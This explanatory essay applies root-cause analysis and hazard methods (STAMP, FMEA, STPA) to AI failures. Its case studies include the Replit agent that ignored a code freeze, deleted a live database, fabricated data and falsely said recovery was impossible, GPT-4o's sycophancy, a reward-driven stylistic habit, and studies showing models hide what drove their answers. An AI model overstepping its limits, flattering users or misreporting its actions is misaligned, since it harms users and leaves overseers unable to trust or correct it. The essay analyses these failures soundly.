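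The compiler fault shows what can happen when engineers stop an investigation too early. In December 2024, they noticed that the most probable token occasionally vanished at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations at mismatched precision, rewrote the code, and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault in a fast approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens. For some batch sizes, that method returned completely wrong results.

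The evidence for this fault is good. Anthropic isolated it in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors, and replaced the approximate method with a slightly slower exact one. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code there as a precaution.

All three faults nearly meet the four conditions people expect of a bug, yet they were hard to find. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, reported two resolved faults on 9 September and added three days later that one of them also affected Opus 3. The explanation could also go a step further. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter,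 Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Anthropic's announced remedies were mainly more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live service, and better debugging tools.

### A flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

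OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed it to a combination of changes in the update, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

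Restoring the old version showed that the update caused the failure, but not which changes in it were responsible. To separate the effects of just the three named changes, OpenAI would have needed eight trained versions, one for each combination of those changes, including none. It reported no such experiment and called its explanation an "early assessment". OpenAI's practice of testing adjustments separately before combining them can't reveal a harm that only the combination produces.

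The second account also traces the failure to a decision. Standard evaluations looked good and a small trial group liked the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". The decision passes the counterfactual test, but so does the decision behind any bad release. Stopping the explanation here is useful because the testers' warning gave OpenAI a reason to wait. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests, planning an optional early trial phase, and committing to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. Those measures could catch failures unrelated to thumbs-up ratings.

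### A setting, a bug and a line of text

In spring 2026, users again reported a decline in quality, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Reported effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | less intelligent work | user reports, and slightly lower scores in earlier internal tests |
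| Old reasoning deleted on every turn instead of once | 26 March to 10 April | forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | the faulty code, which would have this effect |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | worse programming | tests with individual lines removed |

Only the second is a bug in the ordinary sense. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after an hour's break, but the software kept clearing it for the rest of the session. The bug got past human and automated code review, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. The lower effort setting shortened long waits, as its designers intended, but Anthropic later judged that it had made the wrong trade-off.

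The test of the prompt line directly used the counterfactual method. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words, and weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from it. The investigators then removed prompt lines to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of evaluations. On one evaluation, scores were 3% lower with the line. One score in a large set of evaluations might drop by chance, but this one dropped for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line and now runs broad tests for every change to the prompt.

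People outside Anthropic had seen the symptoms. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Her logs could document the failure, but she could not separate its causes because she had no way to switch Anthropic's changes on and off.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit of ChatGPT back to training. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's replies 175% more often than before. With GPT-5.4, investigators found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in others.

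The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of this. But mentions of goblins also increased in replies without that prompt. OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the data sets. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training, probably in part because later training reused the model's own outputs as examples.

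OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. If the investigation had stopped there, the prompt would have looked like the root cause. The mentions returned in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but had begun training before OpenAI found the faulty reward. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its programming tool to suppress them, removed the reward from future training, and filtered creature words out of the training data.

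This explanation is more specific than the one for sycophancy, because the investigators measured the suspected reward on matched outputs. They did not report retraining the same model without the reward, so it is still an inference that the reward caused the behavior. Comparisons with future models won't isolate the reward's effect either, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together.

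### Which step went wrong?

An agent's run leaves a log of messages and actions, which seems to make the cause of a failure easier to locate. Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) built MAST, a catalogue of fourteen ways that teams of language-model agents fail, grouped under system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the result. These labels describe the type of failure, but a developer also needs to know where in the run it happened.

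Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the place with a counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one, adjust the later steps to match, and call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

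Suppose the airline used three agents. One fetches another airline's refund page, one writes a false promise from it, and one approves the reply. Correcting any of the three actions would have kept the false promise from reaching the customer, so all three mistakes are decisive. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, so they blame the fetching agent. That choice is a convention, and an airline might prefer to repair the approving agent because it could also catch false promises with other origins. The definition also assumes that the agents behave correctly after the repaired step, but real agents sample their later actions and may fail in a new way.

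Three experts read the logs and judged which step was decisive. They spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Automatic methods identified the right agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the exact step in at most 14.2%.

Later methods do better. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the dependencies between steps. *ReCast* (2026) includes tests of recent general models that judged one step at a time. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple statistical model to rank a run's steps by their words and character sequences.

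| Method | Failures tested | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| FALAT | automatically designed agent teams | 46.0% |
| FALAT | a hand-built agent team | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, in ReCast | four groups of runs from two benchmarks | 16% to 32% |
| RecordRoute | 218 natural failures | 27.1% |
| RecordRoute | 126 other natural failures | 37.5% |
| RecordRoute | 6,257 failures with planted errors | 90.9% |

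The high score in the last row may partly reflect traces left by planted errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the same benchmark, Who&When Pro, and found that in one part of it the agent's log contained no reasoning after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Duan and colleagues' model still scored 86.75% after they masked the content words. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the model could also be detecting the form of a planted error. On agent frameworks absent from its training data, the model found 49.0% of the errors overall, about the same as always picking the last step.

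Experimenters who plant errors know where those errors are, an advantage that *CatchBench* (2026) stresses. But planting can leave traces, so CatchBench requires, among other checks, that no detector can win just by spotting them. With natural failures, the right answer is uncertain. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all three annotators agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them blamed, and only one annotator blamed 56.1% of them. A method that scores 30% against one set of labels may sometimes have been marked wrong for finding another defensible cause.

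*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a more direct procedure, in which developers plant a fault in a tool, watch their own agent fail, apply a repair, and replay the same fault to see whether the agent still fails. This tests the repair instead of relying on a judge's opinion, but it covers only the faults that someone thought to plant.

### Causes inside the model

Suppose the airline's log shows the right refund page in the context and a false promise in the next message. Any further explanation has to come from the model. Training data attribution estimates how much a training text contributed to an output. A classic method, influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, approximates the effect of giving a text $z$ slightly more weight in training:

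$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $f$ is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the false promise, and $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on text $z$. The gradient of $L$ shows how training on $z$ pushed the weights. The matrix $H$ measures how much the rest of the training data limited their movement, and the gradient of $f$ converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in $f$.

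In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights and found that typical outputs did not come from a handful of texts. For the airline, the method might return thousands of accurate pages about other companies' medical refunds, each with a tiny influence. The estimates are also approximate, and Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that for neural networks they often differ from the result of retraining without the text. Retraining is the proper test, but at an estimated $2.75 million per run for Olmo 3, removing ten suspect groups of pages one at a time would cost $27.5 million, before any repeats with other random seeds. Cheaper tools search the training data for matching phrases, but a match shows only that the model could have seen the words, not that they caused the reply.

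Interpretability research studies the network's internal activity, where experiments are much easier to run. In activation patching, a researcher copies the activity at one place from a good run into a bad run and checks whether the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used related interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found activity that made the model decline questions about unfamiliar people, and found that familiar names triggered other activity that suppressed this reluctance. When they turned on the "familiar" activity for an invented person, the model made up an answer.

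An experiment like this can show that some internal activity contributes to a particular output, but not which training texts produced that activity or whether changing the weights there is a good repair. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact by such tracing was almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. Lindsey's team reported that its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

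### Asking the model why

The easiest way to investigate is to ask the assistant why it promised a refund. The reply may attribute the promise to an outdated policy page, even if no such page was in the assistant's context. The reply is another sample from the same distribution, and training rewards explanations that sound right to readers, who usually can't check them against the computation.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what caused their answers. They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with arguments about the subject. Only one of 426 explanations supporting such answers mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the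 answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59 with its internal activity. Claude described carrying the one, but internally one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

Models have some access to their own states. In a later experiment by Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at detecting and naming a concept that researchers had inserted into its activity. That is too unreliable for an incident report, but a model's explanation can still suggest what to test. If the assistant's explanation points to an ambiguous sentence on the refund page, the engineers can rewrite the sentence and count the false promises again.

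### The invented refund

The airline's engineers could collect 10,000 replies to the illness message after each possible change, with everything else held fixed. The results might look like this:

| Change | False promises in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Delete the encouraging line from the prompt | 50 |
| State on the refund page that illness is no exception | 50 |
| Make both of these changes | 10 |
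| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 4 |
| Hold back any promise that the booking system does not confirm | 2 |

Every change passes the test for this message. Lowering the temperature works well here, but it would make false promises more common on any message where a false promise is already the more likely reply. The engineers therefore have to repeat the comparison on a sample of real messages before they call the temperature a root cause.

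The sentence about illness is easy to add and helps customers who read the page themselves, but it won't prevent an invented refund for a missed connection. Deleting the prompt line might prevent one, but it could make replies about lost luggage curter. The last change doesn't alter the model's tendency. It treats the missing check as the cause, so it also covers stories that nobody has thought of. An airline that can't retrain the model has good reason to stop there, and to make the two text changes as well so that fewer replies have to wait for a clerk. If the supplier replaces the model, the engineers will need to run the comparison again, because the prompt line may affect the new model more, or not at all.

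## Accident: can a system cause harm when nothing in it has failed?

Root cause analysis begins with a failure. Safety engineers begin with harm, which can occur even when every part has worked as its designers specified. Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, defines an accident as any "undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss". A loss, according to Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, involves something that the people concerned value, such as life, property, private information or a good reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its environment. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* puts the relation in one line:

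$$\text{hazard} + \text{environmental conditions} \Rightarrow \text{accident}$$

If those conditions don't hold, nobody loses anything and the event is only an incident.

For the airline, one hazard is that a customer holds a written promise of a refund that the airline will not pay. This leads to a loss if she spends the money she expects to get back, but is an incident if she calls a clerk first and learns the truth. Leveson and Thomas reserve the term "hazard" for states that the system never needs to be in, so "the assistant discusses refunds" would not count, even though it comes before every such loss.

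These definitions don't mention failure. An assistant that answers in the wrong language has failed, but the customer can ask again. Harm without failure is less obvious. Suppose the airline lets customers reserve a fare and pay later the same day. Its refund program, with the sign corrected, counts 24 hours from the reservation, as its specification requires. The assistant, following its own instructions, counts from the time in the confirmation email, which is the time of payment. A customer reserves at 9:00 on Monday, pays at 18:00, and asks how long she has to cancel for a refund. The assistant says until 18:00 on Tuesday. She cancels at noon on Tuesday, 18 hours after paying but 27 hours after reserving, and gets no refund, even though both programs met their specifications.

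### Three models of how accidents happen

The oldest accident model is a chain of failures. In Leveson's example, the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner fails, the cabin floor collapses, the hydraulics fail, and the aircraft crashes. Engineers prevent such accidents by strengthening a link or putting a barrier between two links. In James Reason's 1990 "Swiss cheese" model, the barriers are slices with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Leveson and Thomas regard the two models as essentially equivalent.

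The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a different model in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He described systems by their interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures that would be harmless alone will eventually combine into a disaster. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its problems seldom become disasters. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties normal because he thought them inevitable, and he warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

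The accidents Perrow describes still begin with minor failures. Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), also covers accidents in which nothing fails. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs signalled touchdown. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal and expected, but the software requirements didn't mention these signals. Engineers had started the software early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

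STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Controllers, which can be people, software or organisations, act on a process and receive feedback about it. Each controller relies on a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. Designers set safety constraints, such as a limit on how hard the lander may hit the ground, and an accident happens when the controllers don't enforce one. The lander's software had a wrong process model because it registered a landing that hadn't happened.

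| Model | What leads to the accident | Must a component fail? | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of failures | one failure causes the next | yes | stronger parts, barriers |
| Normal accidents | small failures combine unexpectedly | yes, in small ways | less complexity, more slack |
| STAMP | nobody enforces a safety constraint | no | better control and feedback |

Whether anything failed on the lander depends on what is being judged and against what standard. Leveson judges a component against its specified requirements, and the software met them, so it did not fail. Under the 2004 taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, the lander as a whole failed, because its function was to land, and the omission in the requirements was a specification fault. The two accounts are compatible. A lander built from more reliable copies of the same parts would have crashed in the same way.

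*Engineering a Safer World* describes a harder case, a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material. The system as a whole has failed only if its function includes not harming people nearby.

STAMP also has a weakness, because after any loss an analyst can name some constraint that nobody enforced. No accident could therefore be evidence against STAMP. Its value depends on whether it helps engineers find those constraints before a loss occurs.

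### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted his live database. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Lemkin said the agent had also ignored an instruction to show him changes before making them, fabricated reports and user data, and claimed that recovery was impossible.

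That last claim was false. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. The machine-written entry in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still calls the loss permanent. Most public details come from Lemkin's posts and the agent's own messages. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

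Viewed as a chain of events, the case starts with an ordinary failure, when the agent didn't follow an instruction. Everything after that worked as designed. The agent had access to the live database, and the database carried out a valid command. On this view, the obvious remedy is a more obedient agent, but even an agent that breaks a freeze in only one session out of 1,000 will do so about ten times in 10,000 sessions.

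Perrow's model fits only partly. The coupling was tight because nothing delayed the command, though rollback allowed some slack afterwards. Interactive complexity was low, because a single command did what such commands do and anyone could have foreseen the danger of giving an agent that access.

In STAMP terms, the freeze was a constraint against changing live data. It existed only as text in the agent's context, so Lemkin was relying on the agent to restrain itself. He also received bad feedback. Invented data and a false statement about rollback misled him about both the damage and the remedy. Similarly, an indicator at Three Mile Island showed that a valve had received its command, but not whether it had moved.

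Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists separate databases and safer rollback among Replit's fixes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. These measures enforce the constraint outside the model. An engineer who thinks in chains of events could have proposed the same separation and called it a barrier, so the case doesn't prove STAMP right. But an analyst using STAMP gets there sooner, by asking what enforced the freeze before asking why the agent misbehaved.

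### Doing what was intended, and doing no harm

Lemkin's agent went against its user's wishes, and much AI safety research tries to prevent exactly that. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which she wrote in 2023 for the security firm Trail of Bits, that success would still not make a system safe. Her argument runs as follows:

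1. A system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' intentions and needs.
2. Value alignment means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Intentions and needs are themselves human values, so alignment is a kind of requirement.
3. Safety means that the system does not harm people, the natural environment or assets. It covers harm from failed attempts to carry out the intention, and also harm from carrying it out.
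4. Evidence that a system meets its intention therefore doesn't establish that it is safe.

Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car move into the correct lane for an upcoming turn. The matching safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement while violating the second if it reached the correct lane by cutting in front of a lorry.

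The airline can cause the same kind of harm. Suppose it wants fewer calls to staff, and the assistant achieves this by resolving nearly every conversation in the chat window. A stranded passenger who has run out of medication then can't reach a person.

The strongest reply is that the airline never wanted that. People intend to avoid harm, even when they forget to write it down. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* about a robot that earns a reward for moving a box and knocks over a vase on the way. They write that the designer should have specified something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". If a specification $S$ combines the task with a constraint that rules out every harm, any system that meets $S$ is safe, and step 4 no longer follows.

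Khlaaf writes that even if developers specify alignment so as to prevent harm, they still need risk assessments and additional oversight, because systems that meet well-meant specifications continue to produce harms that nobody had explored. Amodei and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that a room may contain many kinds of "vase" and nobody can list them all.

The reply succeeds logically, because a specification can include safety, and so can the 2004 taxonomy's "function". But a tester cannot check a requirement to "cause no harm" until someone has worked out who could be harmed and how. In the airline's case, someone has to think of the passenger without medication before anyone can test for her situation. Khlaaf's distinction is best read as a division of labour, because the people who write down what a system is for are badly placed to notice what it will do to everyone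 else.

### Why hardware methods fall short

Khlaaf also objects to borrowing methods that engineers developed for random hardware failures, such as FMEA, which lists how each component can fail. Engineers know what each hardware part should do and have measured how often it breaks, but they lack this information for the parts of a neural network. These methods also examine components one at a time, so they miss harm that arises only from the system as a whole. For software, engineers usually rely on a rigorous development process instead. Khlaaf doubts that this approach carries over to learned models either, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

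Some failures of a learned system can be measured, so she goes too far if she means that none can. The airline measured a 2% rate of invented refunds for one message in one service configuration. It could do so only because someone already knew to look for them, and a measured rate does not help anyone find the next hazard.

Khlaaf's own proposal extends the operational domain, or operational design domain (ODD), from self-driving cars to AI systems in general. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not aircraft in general, and Khlaaf thinks it equally futile to assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Assessors should fix the use and then work through five categories, looking for hazards in each and in their combinations. For the airline, the result might begin like this:

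| Category | The airline's assistant | A hazard it brings to light |
|---|---|---|
| Application | booking and refund questions | a customer asks whether she is fit to fly |
| Users and agents | customers, clerks, people who rate replies | clerks approve replies without reading them |
| Vector (the route by which harm travels) | chat window, retrieved pages, booking system | someone plants a false rule on a page |
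| Protected characteristics | age, disability, language | wheelchair users get vaguer answers |
| Assets | money, booking records | a reply reveals another customer's itinerary |

The assessors then rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards, and rate it again. Khlaaf does not specify how to estimate likelihood, which is a large part of the work of assessing a learned model.

Several of these categories concern who could be harmed and what they could lose, so the scheme is closer to a checklist for finding hazards than to the automotive original. The ODD's boundary is also harder to enforce. A car can detect rain and hand over to its driver, but a user can change the subject from baggage to chest pain in one message. Unless a separate check detects that change, the ODD will restrain the assistant no better than Lemkin's freeze restrained his agent.

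### "Accident" in AI safety writing

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system, and theirs is the definition AI researchers cite most widely. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, such as one that gives a robot full reward even if it breaks a vase. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, or it may be right and the system may still learn badly, for example from poor data. The robot that breaks the vase has maximised its reward, so the definition already covers accidents in which nothing malfunctions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly uses "accidental" for unintended harm whether or not any component malfunctions.

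The definition still measures events against what the designer intended. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that this leaves out other people's interests and the companies' conduct. They discuss two fatal crashes, one in 2016 with Tesla's Autopilot engaged and one in 2018 involving an Uber test car. Both products were in effect being tested on public roads, so their makers expected errors. US investigators put much of the blame on weak safeguards. Uber's managers could review recordings of their safety drivers but rarely did.

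In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) trace the causes of the Uber crash further back. They argue that the then common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural. A more careful engineer would have faced the same pressure, so replacing one person might have changed little.

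David Krueger, an AI researcher, wanted to drop the division between accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he writes that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when it was an obvious risk that people didn't take seriously enough, and that "misuse" suggests a villain. In his view, most of the danger comes from people who don't want a disaster but accept some risk of one for their own benefit.

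Several readers replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. John Wentworth associates the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" sounds more like an excuse because it suggests that no particular person did wrong. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some word for an outcome that the people who switched a system on did not want, though he agreed that "accident" and "misuse" don't cover all the cases. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident.

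### Harm that people foresaw

The way engineers use "accident" supports Krueger's critics. They define an accident as an "undesired and unplanned" event, whether or not anyone was careless. The Uber crash was an accident in this sense because the engineers who disabled the brake did not plan for anyone to die, though they may still deserve blame.

Krueger's remark about known side effects is harder to answer when a system runs at scale. Suppose the airline receives 50,000 messages about illness a year and knows that 2% of the replies will invent a refund. If the replies are independent, it can expect about 1,000 false promises, and almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. Nobody planned to mislead any particular customer, so each false promise that costs someone money fits the definition of an accident. But by launching the assistant anyway, the airline in effect decided how many false promises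 there would be and left only the choice of customers to chance. Calling the yearly total an accident is therefore misleading, because the airline chose to impose that cost on other people, and the word doesn't apply at all to the chemical plant that releases toxins every day.

European law largely avoids the issue, because the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. The Act lists four: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 counts harm as indirect when it follows from a person's reliance on the output, as when a doctor acts on a system's wrong reading of a scan.

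The Act defines neither "incident" nor "malfunctioning", but its definition of a serious incident covers both. Recruitment software that works as designed and unlawfully rejects older applicants can therefore cause a serious incident. If only malfunctions counted, a company could answer that its software had ranked applicants exactly as designed. The definition also applies whether or not anyone foresaw the harm.

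The Act's "serious incident" is nearly the opposite of Leveson's "incident", which by definition causes no loss. A false promise that a clerk corrects in time is useful evidence for a safety engineer, but it falls outside the Act's definition because nobody was harmed. The duty to report is narrower still, falling mainly on providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment software, and of the most capable general-purpose models. An airline's refund assistant would not normally be in either group, so the airline could mislead 1,000 customers a year without having to report it under the Act.

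## Hazard analysis: FMEA and STPA applied to learned systems

Hazard analysis tries to find hazards from a description of the system, before they cause accidents and while engineers can still change the design. Researchers have mostly tried two methods on learned models. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in use since the 1940s, starts from the parts of a system and lists how each can fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas built on the STAMP accident model, starts from the losses people want to avoid and looks for unsafe control actions, including those that can occur when no part has failed.

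### One row of an FMEA

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe FMEA in six steps. Analysts list the functions of a component or the steps of a process, then write down the failure modes of each, meaning the ways it can go wrong. For every failure mode they identify the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. They do the same for the cause and how often it occurs, and for the existing controls and how likely these are to detect the problem, with 10 for the least likely. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number:

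$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

One row for the airline's assistant might look like this:

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control | S | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer refund questions from the refund page | Promises a medical refund that doesn't exist | Customer spends money she won't get back | Model departs from the page | Staff read complaints | 6 | 7 | 8 |

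The risk priority number is 336. If the airline adds a program that holds back any promise the booking system doesn't confirm, the detection score might drop to 2 and the risk priority number to 84.

Multiplying the scores can mislead, because they are only ranks. Suppose the assistant occasionally tells a passenger with a heart condition that she is fit to fly, and the analysts score this 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, giving a product of 100. If they score sending people the wrong lost-luggage form 4, 6 and 5, the product is 120, so a team that works from the highest product down will fix the form first.

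### The four steps of STPA

STPA begins with losses and hazards. For the airline, one loss is that a customer loses money, and two hazards can lead to it:

- H1: a customer holds a written promise of a refund that the airline will not pay.
- H2: a customer who could still cancel for a full refund doesn't learn of the deadline in time.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive. Here, managers write the refund page, and engineers configure the assistant and its filter. The filter passes or holds each draft reply, and clerks decide what to do with the held replies. Complaints and conversation logs go back up the structure as feedback.

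In the third step, analysts take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. STPA has four standard types of unsafe control action, and the filter's "hold this reply" can go wrong in all of them:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The filter doesn't hold a reply that promises a medical refund | H1 |
| Provided | The filter holds a correct reply about the deadline an hour before the deadline passes | H2 |
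| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The filter holds a false promise after the chat window has already displayed it | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The filter releases a held false promise after ten minutes, though no clerk has read it | H1 |

In the last step, the analysts look for loss scenarios, the circumstances that could lead to each unsafe action. For the ten-minute release, the engineer who set the limit may have assumed that clerks work through the night. The filter may also have no way to detect whether anyone has opened the reply. Nothing breaks in either scenario, since the filter releases the reply when its programmer intended. The analysts then turn the scenarios into requirements: the filter must hold a promise until a clerk decides, and the customer must see the refund page while she waits.

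STPA's lists of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios grow quickly. In an example from *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

### An image generator analysed twice

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both methods to professional artists' use of text-to-image models. They held three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such models. The lead author then carried out an FMEA and an STPA at each of three stages, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented on the drafts.

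| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker making a storyboard | 11 | 9 |

Both totals are 47, but the researchers call several of the lists non-exhaustive, so the counts don't measure the methods' power. For the training data, the FMEA covered six filtering steps described in the published documentation of Parti, a Google image model. Twelve of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications. In one, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words. These words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished model might misinterpret prompts from artists in those groups. Rismani and colleagues also found this problem through the STPA, and knew of no earlier discussion of it.

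The STPA also found coordination problems between teams. The people responsible for ethical and legal requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. At the next stage, the product team adjusted the image model but never saw the results of the filter that screened the model's images.

These findings partly reflect how the analysts first described the system. Parti's documentation lists operations on data, and an FMEA of those operations has no row for a late message between colleagues. An analyst who added "agree the requirements" as a process step could have found the same problem with FMEA. STPA made it harder to overlook because its control structure has to include whoever gives instructions.

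Another weakness of the comparison is that one person led all six analyses, so ideas from one method could easily carry over to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

### PHASE

STPA did better at capturing how a company's own organisation creates hazards, and part of the team developed it further. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, introduced PHASE, the Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems, and have since revised it. It is a guideline for applying STPA to learned models, and they derived it from three cases:

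- a linear regression, under development in the Netherlands, that warns of late-onset sepsis in premature babies
- a reinforcement learning system, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes
- text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards

The four steps still applied in all three, but each needed some reinterpretation. The analysts expanded losses to include privacy and creativity as well as injury and poor performance. They drew system boundaries around stages of development and use instead of around the model, because developers can choose the data but not what the model learns from it.

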